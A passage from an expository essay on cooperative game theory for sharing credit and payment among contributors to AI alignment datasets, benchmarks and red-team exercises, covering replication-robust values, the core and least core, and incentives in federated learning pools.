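| Similarity penalty, λ = 1 | 11 each | 5.4 | 2.7 | 51.9 |
| Banzhaf | 30 each | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Robust Shapley | 30 each | 20 | 10 | 30 |

All three remedies remove A's profit, but they increase B's loss. A's second account costs B a third of their pay under the Shapley value, half under the Banzhaf value, two thirds under the robust Shapley value and three quarters under the penalty. A rival willing to earn less can therefore hurt B more than before. People who only copy others' data also still get paid. If the third account belongs to someone who stole the data, that person receives $15,000 under the Banzhaf value.

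Scaling the payments up to use the whole $60,000 would undo the protection, because three identical accounts would each get $20,000 again. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both pay out the full total and resist replication if the sellers are anonymous. In the two-seller example, a rule that pays everything out and can't distinguish the three accounts must give each a third, so whoever owns two gets more than half. A project that uses one of these remedies must therefore decide where the unpaid money goes, and it should not go to the person who decides which submissions are similar.

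The experiments are limited but support the theory. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on forest-cover records and two image collections, starting with three to five honest players and one replicator. In the forest-cover test, each honest player had 1,000 records and the replicator's accounts all held the same 1,000. The replicator's share of the payments rose with more copies under the Shapley value on every dataset, but not under the Banzhaf or robust Shapley values.

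The robust values were harder to estimate than the ordinary Shapley value. With 64 sampled coalitions, the average errors of Han and colleagues' sampling method ranged across the three datasets from 6% to 13% for the Shapley value, 20% to 42% for the Banzhaf value and 19% to 60% for the robust Shapley value. Contributors may not welcome protection from fraud if it makes their pay depend more on chance in the sampling.

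A slightly reworded copy may not look similar enough to trigger the similarity penalty. Han and colleagues' rules are less vulnerable to such alterations. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any coalition that already has another version, altering k copies gains at most (k + 1)ε more than exact copying.

Another approach is to charge for each account. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market in which everyone who supplies data must also buy the resulting model and pay according to how much it improves on their own model. Each extra account must pay too, so the market can pay out everything it collects and still resist replication. The paper tests this with one party that had images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8 and another that had 2 and 8. When the second party added four replicas, its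 combined Shapley value rose under plain accuracy, but the two sides stayed equal under the new value function.

Their proof assumes that each dataset adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. Han and colleagues found the opposite in their neural networks. The scheme is also much better suited to hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model than to annotators or red-teamers, who have no use for the finished model.

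Both papers assume that copies leave the model essentially unchanged. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this with ten parties that each had 1,000 images of one digit. Adding as many as 50 replicas of one party reduced overall accuracy only slightly, although extra copies of the 4s made the model a little worse at recognising 0s. The assumption fails for the shortcut that sums the effects of preference sources, so a project using that shortcut has to remove duplicates first.

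For most alignment projects, checking identities is probably the best remedy. Once the organisers know two accounts belong to Ben, they can merge them and return to the original $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000. This also deals with split accounts and still pays out the full total. Organisers can keep names confidential for red-teamers who want to stay anonymous. Identity checks won't catch someone who copies a stranger's work or recruits friends to hold accounts, so the organisers still need dated submissions and someone to investigate suspicious matches.

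### Near-identical reports and questions

Equal splitting of red-team findings has the same weakness as the two-seller market. Farah, Goran and Hana received 6, 6 and 7 points for the three flaws they found. If Goran files both of his reports again from a second account, the flaw of severity 9 appears to have four finders and the flaw of severity 6 appears to have three. Goran's total rises to 8.5, while Farah's falls to 4.25 and Hana's to 6.25. Giving points to only the first reporter would remove his gain, but then nobody would receive points for confirming a flaw.

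A similarity penalty would be a particularly bad choice here. All three testers found the most severe flaw, which is good evidence that it is real and easy to trigger. Even a mild penalty that halves a report's value for each matching report would cut each tester's 3 points to 0.75. Together, the testers would earn 2.25 points for the best-confirmed flaw instead of 9. It makes more sense to merge accounts that belong to the same owner and leave honest overlaps unpenalized.

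A tester can also present one flaw as several. If Hana describes her jailbreak in two ways and the judges record two flaws of severity 4, she gets 8 points from a single account. No rule for dividing the total can correct this, because the total is wrong. Judges could count two reports as one flaw whenever the same repair would fix both, though they may not know whether it would until someone attempts it.

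If a project values benchmark questions by their total information, ten rewordings of a question worth 0.25 units will appear to be worth 2.5. The calculation assumes a model's answers are independent once its ability is known, but a model that gets one version right will usually get the others right too. The project should value each family of rewordings as one question. Rewordings can still help test whether a model is consistent, and the project should pay for that test separately.

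Using the reduction in standard error as the value function discourages volume but rewards writers for splitting their work. Suppose a benchmark has 25 units of information and two writers each add 50 new units. They should each get $30,000 from a $60,000 fund. If one of them registers their questions as two batches of 25 units, that writer's share rises to about $32,500. Valuing equal-sized batches and adding up the values by writer restores the even split. Here this requires no model training, because it amounts to paying each writer in proportion to the information they added.

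## Payments that give no group a reason to leave

An organiser can merge Ben's duplicate accounts, pay everyone their Shapley value, and still lose contributors. Under the 40, 10 and 10 split, Ana and Ben receive $50,000 between them, but they could earn $60,000 without Chen. If nothing ties them to the project, they can leave him out and share an extra $10,000. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more on its own than it is paid.

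Let xᵢ be the amount that contributor i receives. A division is in the core if the amounts add up to v(N) and, for every coalition S,

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S.

### The only stable division of the benchmark money

For the benchmark, the core contains only one division. Ana and Ben must together receive at least $60,000, which leaves nothing for Chen. Ana and Chen must also together receive at least $60,000, which leaves nothing for Ben. Ana therefore gets the full $60,000. No group can do better by leaving, because every group that earns anything includes her.

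This is roughly what would happen if Ben and Chen had to compete for a place. Suppose Ana agrees to pay Ben 10. Chen, who would otherwise get nothing, offers to do the work for 9. Ben then offers to do it for 8, and the price keeps falling until neither earns anything.

A contributor's payment in the core is never more than their leave-one-out payment. The contributors other than i must together receive at least v(N∖{i}), so at most v(N) − v(N∖{i}) remains for i. This maximum is zero for Ben and Chen.

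Ben and Chen get zero in the core because they failed to coordinate, which has nothing to do with the quality of their prompts. If they agreed to negotiate as a pair, they would be as indispensable as Ana, and the core would allow any split between her and the pair. The best argument that zero is fair to Chen is that he adds nothing to what Ana and Ben can do, so any money he gets comes from people who didn't need him. But the same is true of Ben, and the benchmark needs one of them. Prompt writers who expected to get zero would also have little reason to start, which would leave Ana with a protocol and no income. If the project asked both Ben and Chen to write prompts, paying Ana 40 and each of them 10 seems clearly fairer, and the core is more useful as a warning about what Ana could demand.

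Choosing a split from the core also makes copying more harmful. If Ana and Ben had made the benchmark without Chen, any split of the $60,000 between them would be in the core. Once a stranger registers a copy of Ben's prompts, Ben gets nothing in the core, whereas his Shapley value falls from $30,000 to $10,000.

### Three teams and an empty core

Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose a benchmark must cover cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons to earn $60,000, and each of three teams writes prompts for a different pair of these topics. Any two teams cover all three topics and can earn the full $60,000. One team alone earns nothing, and all three together can still earn only $60,000.

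If the first two teams take 30 each, the third can offer one of them 35 and keep 25. The team that loses its partner can then make a better offer of its own, and the bargaining need never end. A stable division would have to pay every pair at least 60. Each team belongs to two pairs, so adding up the three conditions gives

2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 180.

The teams would need 90 in total, and they have 60.

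The least core accepts some underpayment but makes the largest underpayment as small as possible. It contains the solutions to this problem: minimise ε, subject to the payments adding up to v(N) and

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε

for every coalition S. For the three teams, adding up the pairs' conditions now gives 120 ≥ 180 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 20. When ε is 20, every pair must receive at least 40, so no team can receive more than 20. The payments have to add up to 60, so each team gets exactly 20, and every pair gets 20 less than it could earn alone.

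The Shapley value also pays these teams $20,000 each, but unlike the least core, it doesn't measure how fragile the arrangement is. A pair gains nothing by leaving if starting again would cost it $20,000, or if it would forfeit that much under a contract. To remove the temptation entirely, an outside funder would have to add $30,000 in total, raising each team's payment to $30,000.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 published a general test for whether the core is empty. Give every coalition S a weight λ_S of zero or more, so that for each contributor the weights of the coalitions they belong to add up to 1. Mathematicians call such weights balanced. The core is non-empty exactly when

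Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced set of weights.

The weights can be read as a timetable in which each contributor divides one year among coalitions, and a coalition that works together for half the year produces half its value. The core is empty if some timetable produces more than everyone would by working together all year. If each pair of the three teams works together for half the year, the pairs produce a total of 3 × ½ × 60 = 90. In the original benchmark, every productive coalition needs Ana, who has only one year, so no timetable can produce more than 60.

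One direction of the proof is easy. If we multiply each coalition's core condition by its weight and add the results, every xᵢ has a total weight of 1. The weighted payments therefore sum to v(N), which must be at least Σ λ_S v(S). The converse, that the core is non-empty whenever the condition holds, follows from the theory of linear programming.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) points out that when every coalition earns either everything or nothing, the core is non-empty only if some contributor is indispensable, as Ana is. Payments in the core then give nothing to contributors who aren't indispensable.

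### Contributions that reinforce each other

Stability is much easier to achieve when people add more to a large group than to a small one. In a convex game, a contributor's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. An equivalent condition is that, for any two coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Shapley proved in *Cores of convex games* (1971) that the core of a convex game is never empty and always contains the Shapley value.

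The Shapley value of a convex game is in the core because it is an average of divisions that are in the core, and any such average is also in the core. Each of these divisions comes from one order in which people could join, and pays each person the rise in value when they join. Each member of a coalition T joins a group that contains all the earlier members of T, and perhaps other people too. By convexity, that member adds at least as much as they would have added to the earlier members of T alone. The members of T therefore receive at least v(T) between them, which puts the division in the core.

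The benchmark is not convex, because Ben adds 60 to Ana alone but nothing to Ana and Chen together. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what happens if a benchmark still earns 60 with one set of prompts but earns more with two.

| Income with both sets | What the core can pay Ben | Ben's Shapley value | Shapley division in the core? | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | No | No |
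| 72 | 0 to 12 | 14 | No | No |
| 75 | 0 to 15 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 120 | 0 to 60 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

The Shapley division becomes stable at 75, but the game doesn't become convex until 120. Inarra and Usategui (1993) describe two broader classes of games in which the Shapley value is always in the core.

Overlapping data usually break convexity because they have diminishing returns. In the example of split accounts, one, two, three and four units of data are worth 60, 84, 96 and 102. If each unit belongs to a different person, each can claim 60 for working alone. The claims total 240, but there is only 102 to share. The least core pays each person 25.5, which is 34.5 less than they could claim alone.

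Red-team findings have the same problem. Farah, Goran and Hana found flaws with a total severity of 19, but working alone they would have scored 15, 15 and 13. Their Shapley values are 6, 6 and 7. The least core subtracts the same 8 points from each solo score, which gives them 7, 7 and 5. Hana therefore drops from first place to last, although only she found the third flaw. A project that wants testers to search where nobody else has looked should prefer the Shapley value here.

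### The case for the core in data valuation

*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) recommends the least core for valuing training data. Its main argument is that a buyer who pays a group of suppliers less than the group's data could earn on its own gives them a reason to withhold it.

They also argue that the least core gives up little fairness. It can contain many divisions, so they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared payments, called the egalitarian least core. This division satisfies every Shapley axiom except linearity. They see little need for linearity when value means accuracy on a whole test set, because nobody then has to add up separate values for each question. That is a good argument for test questions, but it doesn't address contributors who might disagree over which projects to pool.

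Yan and Procaccia also say, wrongly, that the egalitarian core coincides with the Shapley value in convex games. In the last row of the table, the division with the smallest sum of squares gives each of the three people 40, while the Shapley value gives Ana 60 and the others 30 each.

Yan and Procaccia infer from behavioural research that people see the core as fair. This research includes a 1988 study by M. A. Williams, in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divided money in markets. But people may accept a division because they have no bargaining power, as Ben would if Chen kept undercutting him.

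Their last argument concerns computation. The least core has one condition for every coalition, so they draw coalitions at random and solve the problem with only those conditions. Let ε* be the true least-core underpayment. With a probability of at least 1 − Δ, the result underpays no more than a fraction δ of all coalitions by more than ε*, provided that the number of sampled coalitions is of the order of

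(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ².

For 20 sources and δ = 0.1, n/δ² is 2,000, which must be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The total number of coalitions is about a million. The method doesn't require knowing ε*, because leaving out conditions can't raise the smallest possible ε.

If the project tolerates a little extra underpayment, the required number grows only with the logarithm of n. But it also grows with the square of the ratio of the highest to the lowest value among non-empty coalitions. In Ana's benchmark some coalitions are worth zero, so the ratio is infinite and the result gives no guarantee.

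A guarantee about most coalitions may also miss small groups, which probably find it easiest to leave together. With 20 contributors, only about 0.6% of coalitions have four or fewer members, so a division could satisfy 99% of all coalitions and still underpay every group that small. But the project can choose how to sample coalitions, so it could draw small groups more often.

Yan and Procaccia tested the least core by ranking training examples, removing the highest-ranked ones 5% at a time, and retraining the model. If accuracy falls quickly, the removed examples were important to the model. With equal computing budgets, the least core did clearly better than estimated Shapley values on artificial data and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish.

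In a less favourable replication, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, found that the least core had an advantage only in identifying the most valuable examples. On the photographs the difference in accuracy was about 0.5%, which they considered inconclusive. Shapley values detected about 50% more of the wrong labels in a collection of emails. They also doubt that either method is ready for setting pay, because most examples have values close to zero and can change rank when the calculation is repeated.

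*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) develops ways to approximate the least core without solving a large optimisation problem. The simplest method takes a fixed ε, starts with equal payments, and goes through the coalitions in turn. If a coalition is more than ε short, the method divides the shortfall beyond ε equally among its members, then adjusts everyone's payments to restore the correct total. The version used in the experiments samples coalitions in batches and searches for the smallest ε at the same time.

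Gemp and colleagues repeated the removal test with a budget of 50,000 coalition scores. On two standard datasets, Boston Housing and Diabetes, removing the data that ranked highest under the least core did more damage than removing the data with the highest Shapley values. The reverse was true on Chatbot Arena, which is much closer to alignment data because it consists of 33,000 human comparisons between answers from 20 language models. The players were 1,000 of these comparisons, and a coalition's value depended on how well model ratings based on its comparisons predicted 10,000 others.

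One dataset isn't enough to show which method is better for preference data in general. The removal test also measures only how well a method ranks data. It doesn't test whether suppliers would stay, and keeping them is the main reason for using the core.

A more principled difference is how the two methods treat contributions that help a small coalition but harm the full one. The least core pays contributor i at most v(N) − v(N∖{i}) + ε, so the harm to the full coalition limits the payment. The Shapley value averages over coalitions of all sizes, so gains in small coalitions can offset that harm. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studied this in image classifiers, where the players are parts of a picture. Shapley values often gave more credit than the least core did to parts that lowered the score for the correct label once the rest of the picture was visible.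 The Shapley value could likewise give too much credit to a data source that helps an untrained model but damages a well-trained one.

### Searching for underpaid groups

Harris and colleagues use the least core to divide credit among the people whose work an AI system reads while producing an answer. If a chatbot draws on 32 web pages, for example, the pages' creators are the players. The whole answer is worth 1, and a coalition is worth 1 if its pages are enough to answer the question correctly, and 0 otherwise. The true value function v is unknown, so they compute an estimate v̂ by asking a language model to answer from the coalition's pages alone.

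The least-core problem is the same as before, with v̂ in place of v:

minimise ε, subject to Σ uᵢ = 1 and Σ uᵢ ≥ v̂(S) − ε for every S,

where uᵢ is creator i's share, between 0 and 1. The first sum runs over all creators and the second over the members of S. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely, but 32 pages give about 4.3 billion conditions. Harris and colleagues therefore use constraint generation, which adds conditions only as they turn out to matter:

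1. Start with the conditions for a few coalitions.
2. Find the payments that make ε as small as possible under those conditions.
3. Search for a coalition that these payments leave more than ε short.
4. Add its condition and solve again. Stop when the search finds no such coalition.

With the three teams, suppose the search starts with only the condition for teams 1 and 2. Payments of 30, 30 and 0 satisfy it with ε = 0. But teams 1 and 3 together receive 30 and could earn 60. Adding their condition changes the payments to 60, 0 and 0. Teams 2 and 3 now receive nothing and could earn 60. Adding their condition gives each team 20 with ε = 20, and no coalition falls more than 20 short of what it could earn.

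In all-or-nothing problems like this one, if adding a member never turns success into failure, the only coalitions that matter are those that succeed but would fail if any member left. Every other successful coalition contains one of these and receives at least as much. If the search always finds the worst-paid successful coalition, each successful coalition missing from the initial list adds at most one search.

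In practice, the search for an underpaid group usually has to be approximate. Harris and colleagues try random sampling and also ask a language model which group looks underpaid. Random sampling has a guarantee similar to Yan and Procaccia's. If the procedure runs for at most T rounds and checks at least (1/δ) · log(T/γ) coalitions in each, then with probability at least 1 − γ, at most a fraction δ of coalitions are underpaid by more than the least-core amount for v̂. For 100 rounds and δ = γ = 0.05, this requires checking about 150 coalitions per round.

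Errors in v̂ are a separate problem. Harris and colleagues prove that

|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max Σ λ_S |v(S) − v̂(S)|,

where ε* and ε̂ are the least-core underpayments for v and v̂. The maximum is over all ways of drawing a coalition at random that include every contributor with the same probability, and λ_S is the chance of drawing S.

The theorem holds because a randomly drawn coalition gives a lower limit on the largest underpayment. Suppose someone picks one of the three pairs of teams at random. The pair could earn 60 on its own. Each team has a 2/3 chance of being in the pair, so however the three teams divide their 60, the pair receives 40 on average. The average shortfall is 20, so the largest must be at least 20. The highest lower limit of this kind always equals the least-core underpayment. Replacing v with v̂ changes each average shortfall by no more than the average error, and the theorem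 follows.

A few badly placed errors can therefore matter a lot. In an example from Harris and colleagues, the contributors are split equally into groups A and B. A coalition's true worth is 1 if it contains all of A, and 0 otherwise. The estimate also gives 1 to any coalition that contains all of B. (The paper defines the estimate with "and" where its result needs "or".) With 32 contributors, the two functions disagree on only about one coalition in 65,500. Yet the true least-core underpayment is 0, while the estimated one is ½, because the estimate values A and B at 1 each and there is only 1 to divide. The theorem allows an even larger gap here, of up to 16/17, because a draw can include everyone equally often and still land mostly on the misjudged coalitions. The same errors would also move half of the total credit from A to B under the Shapley value.

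Harris and colleagues ran the experiments on 32 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering questions from several documents, and 32 questions they generated. Scoring a coalition took two calls to a language model, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer. To compare methods, they scored 4,096 other random coalitions and measured the 99th percentile of underpayment rather than the maximum, which a single mistaken answer could distort.

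With 32 documents per question, constraint generation with random search had the same underpayment on BrowseComp-Plus as Yan and Procaccia's method, about 0.64, but used a median of about 2,200 calls instead of 8,192. Searches guided by a language model used a median of 64 to 145 calls, but their underpayment ranged from 0.51 to 0.80 across the versions and datasets.

The methods also credited different documents. Yan and Procaccia's sampling gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents, because random coalitions often contained them alongside a document with the answer. The guided searches credited at most 2% of irrelevant documents, but they gave nothing to as many as 47% of the documents that were supposed to contain the answer, compared with 3.6% for sampling. For paying people, missing nearly half of the best contributions seems at least as bad as making small payments to people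 who didn't help. The labels in BrowseComp-Plus were unreliable, though. Some "irrelevant" documents contained useful facts, and only 64% of the documents labelled as sufficient led to a correct answer by themselves.

An underpayment of 0.64 means that some coalitions received less than they could have claimed, by 64% of the total value. A faster search can't fix this if the documents are interchangeable, because even the most stable division, which the least core finds, can be very unstable. If k separate groups of documents can each answer the question, at least one group must receive no more than 1/k of the total value, so the underpayment is at least 1 − 1/k. That minimum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.67 for three.

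### Whether the group could really leave

Division rules can describe what people deserve or predict how they will bargain. Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020) make this distinction in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* and explain that the prediction assumes people who get too little will leave and deal with each other instead. The argument for the core depends heavily on this assumption, which often fails for alignment work.

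In data valuation, v(S) counts what a model could learn from the data in S, but the people who supply the data usually can't train a model. Suppose the four units of data are useless without a developer, and the developer is counted as a fifth contributor. In the core, each supplier then gets at most 102 − 96 = 6, and the developer gets at least 78. A division that gives the developer everything is also in the core. When the calculation assumed that any group of suppliers could get a developer for free, each supplier got 25.5 in the least core.

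People who leave a group may also have to compete with those they left. In the market with two identical datasets, the value function treats each seller as able to earn $60,000 alone. But if both sell separately, a buyer needs only one copy, so neither can expect the full price. A red-teamer who leaves with a jailbreak that two others have also found is in a similar position, especially if the only buyer is the company that makes the model. The value function overstates what people could earn by leaving because it gives each coalition a single value, regardless of what everyone else does. Overlap is also the most common reason the core is empty, so some of that apparent instability isn't real.

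Ana and Ben can credibly threaten to exclude Chen before the work starts or when the group negotiates over the next version. Once the $60,000 is in the bank, they can't earn it again by leaving Chen out.

To leave, a group must also be able to organise. Gemp and colleagues note that the theory assumes people can make fully binding contracts. An arbitrary few hundred of the 3,603 Community Alignment annotators are unlikely to find each other across five countries and agree to sell their labels together. AILuminate's three prompt suppliers could organise more easily, but they would need a new standard and evaluator, and a breakaway benchmark would probably be less useful for comparing results.

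For a project with a few organisations, it makes more sense to list the groups that could plausibly leave and estimate what each would earn elsewhere, after the cost of leaving. There may be only five or ten such groups, so an organiser can check by hand that each is paid at least that much. Under the 40, 10 and 10 split, Ana and either prompt writer together receive $10,000 less than they could earn as a pair. If starting again would cost them at least that much in legal fees, delay and lost reputation, the Shapley division is already stable.

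If losing either Ben or Chen would cost the project only $4,000, no stable division can pay either of them more than $4,000, and Ana must get at least $52,000. Before anyone starts work, while Ben and Chen can still refuse to write the prompts Ana needs, the group can avoid this by signing an agreement to pay Ana $40,000 and Ben and Chen $10,000 each.

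## Joining when the reward is the shared output

Some collaborations have no money to divide. Each member contributes data and gets back the pooled dataset, or a model trained on it. Either is easy to copy, so one member's copy leaves no less for the others. Each member has to decide whom to work with, since a partner's data can make the shared model better or worse for that member.

### Choosing partners

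Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Each player ranks the groups they could belong to and cares only about who else is in their own group. The outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group, possibly alone. A partition is core-stable if no set of players would all rather form a group of their own. The core also rules out breakaway groups in games with payments, but in those games a project can keep someone by paying them more.

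Some hedonic games have no stable partition. Suppose three labs each prefer working in a pair to working alone or all together. Lab 1 prefers lab 2 as a partner, lab 2 prefers lab 3, and lab 3 prefers lab 1. If labs 1 and 2 pair up, lab 2 leaves for lab 3. Lab 3 then leaves for lab 1, and lab 1 leaves for lab 2, which restores the first pair.

### More data against less relevant data

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, applied this idea to federated learning, in which members train models on their own data and a coordinator averages the results, so nobody hands over raw records. In their simplest version, each player is estimating a single average. Suppose research groups A, B and C work in different countries, and each wants to know how harmful people in its own country consider a certain kind of chatbot answer. Let μₑ be the typical variance of individual ratings within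 a country, and σ² the variance of the true averages between countries. A group with n_j ratings has an expected squared error of μₑ/n_j on its own. If it joins a coalition that has N ratings in total and uses one pooled average, its error becomes

μₑ/N + σ² · [ Σ nᵢ² + (N − n_j)² ] / N²,

where the sum runs over the other members. The first term is random error, which falls as the pool grows. The second is the bias from using ratings that describe other countries.

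Donahue and Kleinberg work through three cases with μₑ = 10 and σ² = 1. The table lists the errors of A, B and C in that order.

| Ratings held | Everyone alone | A and B together, C alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |

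When each participant has 5 ratings, only the grand coalition is stable, and when each has 25, only working alone is stable. In the last row, the stable outcome is A and B working together without C. C's error would be lowest (0.39) if it worked with just one of them, but that partner's error would be 1.72, so A and B prefer to work with each other.

If M members have n ratings each, the formula simplifies to

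σ² + (μₑ/n − σ²)/M.

When n is below μₑ/σ², which is 10 here, the bracket is positive and every new member lowers everyone's error, while above that threshold every new member raises it. When members have different amounts of data, working alone is still the only stable outcome if they are all above the threshold. If each member has one of two amounts, one below the threshold and one above it, Donahue and Kleinberg prove only a weaker kind of stability, called individual stability, in which nobody can gain by moving alone to a group that would accept them.

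The result for large amounts of data depends on requiring everyone to use the same estimate. If each member can blend the pooled estimate with its own, joining always beats working alone, although several members may still prefer to leave together. In one example, three members have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. The three have an error of 0.280 when the fourth takes part and 0.278 when it does not.

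With fine-grained weighting, each member chooses a separate weight for every other member's estimate. The grand coalition is then always stable, because a member can give unhelpful data a weight of zero. In the case with 25 ratings each, the best weights are about 81% on a group's own estimate and 9.5% on each of the others. These weights reduce the error to 0.32, compared with 0.4 when a group works alone and 0.8 with a single pooled average. A safety project that labels its data by source, so that members can weight the sources themselves, should therefore keep its members more easily than one that releases only a blended model.

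A stable partition isn't always the best one overall. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) add up everyone's error, weighted by how much data they have, for the version with a single shared model. They prove that any stable partition has at most nine times the lowest possible total error. Putting everyone together, or leaving everyone alone, can be worse than the best partition by any factor.

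### Costs of taking part

Taking part also uses computing time and staff, and may expose private data. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) includes these costs and adds a coordinator who earns money from the models and can pay members. A coalition's surplus is its benefit minus its costs. A payment rule is budget-feasible if, for every coalition, the members' net gains add up to no more than the surplus.

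Hasan gives each pair of members a number, positive if they help each other and negative if they don't. Both members receive that amount whenever they are in the same coalition. Suppose the number is 4 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and −5 for A and C. If A and B work together, each gets 4. B would get only 3 by moving to C, and C would get 3 − 5 = −2 by joining A and B, so nobody gains by moving.

Under this rule, there is always a Nash-stable partition, meaning one in which no member would gain by moving alone. Whenever someone moves, the sum of the pair numbers within coalitions changes by exactly the mover's gain. Each self-interested move therefore raises the sum, and because the number of partitions is finite, the moves must eventually stop. Unlike core stability, Nash stability doesn't prevent several members from leaving together.

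Hasan tested the rule on four participants with different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, in five random set-ups. It led to the most valuable partition every time. Putting everyone together produced 26.4% less value on average, and in three set-ups the best outcome was for all four to work alone. Dividing each coalition's surplus equally left no Nash-stable partition in three of the five. The rule did less well when accuracy was worth a fifth as much. Two set-ups were then infeasible, and in one of the others, requiring stability reduced the value to 22.5% below the best possible. Results from four small image classifiers can't establish what would happen with language models, but they are a good reason to test a pool before assuming that everyone belongs in it. The coordinator must also know everyone's costs, which companies may not want to reveal.

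### Free-riding on the pool

If members still have to collect their data, each has a reason to let the others do it. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) describes a member whose net benefit is the trained model's accuracy minus a cost of c for each data point the member collects. Suppose accuracy with m points is 0.95 − 2/√m, one of the simple forms the paper uses, and c is 0.001. A member working alone would collect 100 points, because any further point would cost more than it added to accuracy. Accuracy would be 0.75, the total cost 0.1 and the net benefit 0.65.

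Suppose ten such members pool their data and all receive the resulting model. Once the pool has 100 points, nobody has a reason to add another, so the pool ends up no larger than what one member would have collected alone. If costs differ, only the member with the lowest cost contributes. If the task is too expensive for anyone to start alone, the pool stays empty.

Their remedy, accuracy shaping, makes the quality of a member's model depend on what that member contributes:

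1. For the first 100 points, which the member would have collected anyway, the member gets a model trained only on their own data.
2. Each further point earns slightly more accuracy than it costs.
3. This continues until the member's model is as accurate as one trained on the whole pool.

In the example, each member contributes about 261 points, the pool grows to about 2,600, and accuracy reaches 0.91. Everyone receives the full model, so the organiser never has to carry out the threat to give members a worse one.

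But each member now spends 0.26 on data and is left with 0.65, the same as working alone. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the whole gain goes to the people who use the model. Nine of the ten members were better off when they could free-ride, because they got an accuracy of 0.75 and spent nothing. The scheme therefore suits a regulator or funder who wants as much data as possible, but members would probably vote against it. They might accept a milder rule that gives the full model to anyone who contributes 100 points. Accuracy would then be about 0.89 and each member's net benefit about 0.79, which is better for all ten than either free-riding or accuracy shaping.

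The analysis assumes that all of a member's data points are equally useful and that nobody submits fakes. The main version also requires the organiser to know everyone's costs. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) objects that members must send their data to a central server, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

A simpler remedy is to trade data one for one. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose a rule in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* under which each pair of members swaps as many data points as the smaller contributor has collected. Members who collect 100, 300 and 500 points end up with 300, 700 and 900, and a member who collects nothing receives nothing. Hakim and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium that every member likes at least as much as any other equilibrium, and that no other outcome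 could be better for one member without being worse for another. The drawback is that the smallest contributor in this example never sees 600 of the 900 points, although copying them would take no extra work.

### Better models for larger contributors

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, use Shapley values to decide how good a model each party should get. They measure the value of data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. If φ* is the largest Shapley value, party i receives a model worth

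rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ · v(N),

where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The rewards can add up to more than v(N) because several parties can have copies of the same model.

In their example, two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, which gives Shapley values of 5 and 3. The first party always gets the full model, worth 8. With ρ = 1, the second party gets 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it could achieve alone, so it has no reason to join. Lowering ρ to 0.92 raises its reward to about 5, and ρ = 0.5 gives it 6.2. With ρ = 0, both parties get the full model, and contributing more earns nothing extra.

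The organiser produces a weaker model for a party by adding random noise to the other parties' data before training. The party's own data stay clean, so it can't improve the model by training on them again. The measure of value is imperfect, because in some tests on diabetes and housing data, about 15% of the reward models made worse predictions than a model trained on the party's own data.

Sim and colleagues also assume that the parties are honest and trust the organiser. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) explains that a dishonest party could submit duplicate data to earn a better model, or add noise to its data so that the others benefit less.

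### When withholding makes people less safe

All these schemes work by withholding something from people who contribute little. This is a serious problem when the output is a safety resource, because the harm falls mostly on people who had no say in how much anyone contributed. Suppose a pool could train a filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests, but a small company has earned only a version that catches 80%. Out of every 1,000 dangerous requests to the company's chatbot, 200 get through instead of 50.

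One-for-one exchange and Shapley-based rewards routinely give small contributors less. Accuracy shaping is better in this respect because, if everyone responds as the theory predicts, it only threatens to give them less. But companies may not believe the threat. An organiser who cares about safety will find it hard to refuse a working filter to a company whose users need it, and a company that expects the organiser to give in has no reason to contribute.

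It seems better to give every developer the finished safeguards and reward contribution with something else, such as a vote on what the pool collects next. It can make sense to restrict raw attack prompts, since they are dangerous in the wrong hands. Access should then depend on whether a developer needs the prompts and can keep them secure, rather than on how many it supplied.

Anyone can download a published benchmark, including companies that contributed nothing, so organisers can't reward a contribution with a better copy. They could keep some questions private and give contributors early results on them, but most of the reward has to be something else, such as cash prizes or authorship.

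### Rivals and research groups

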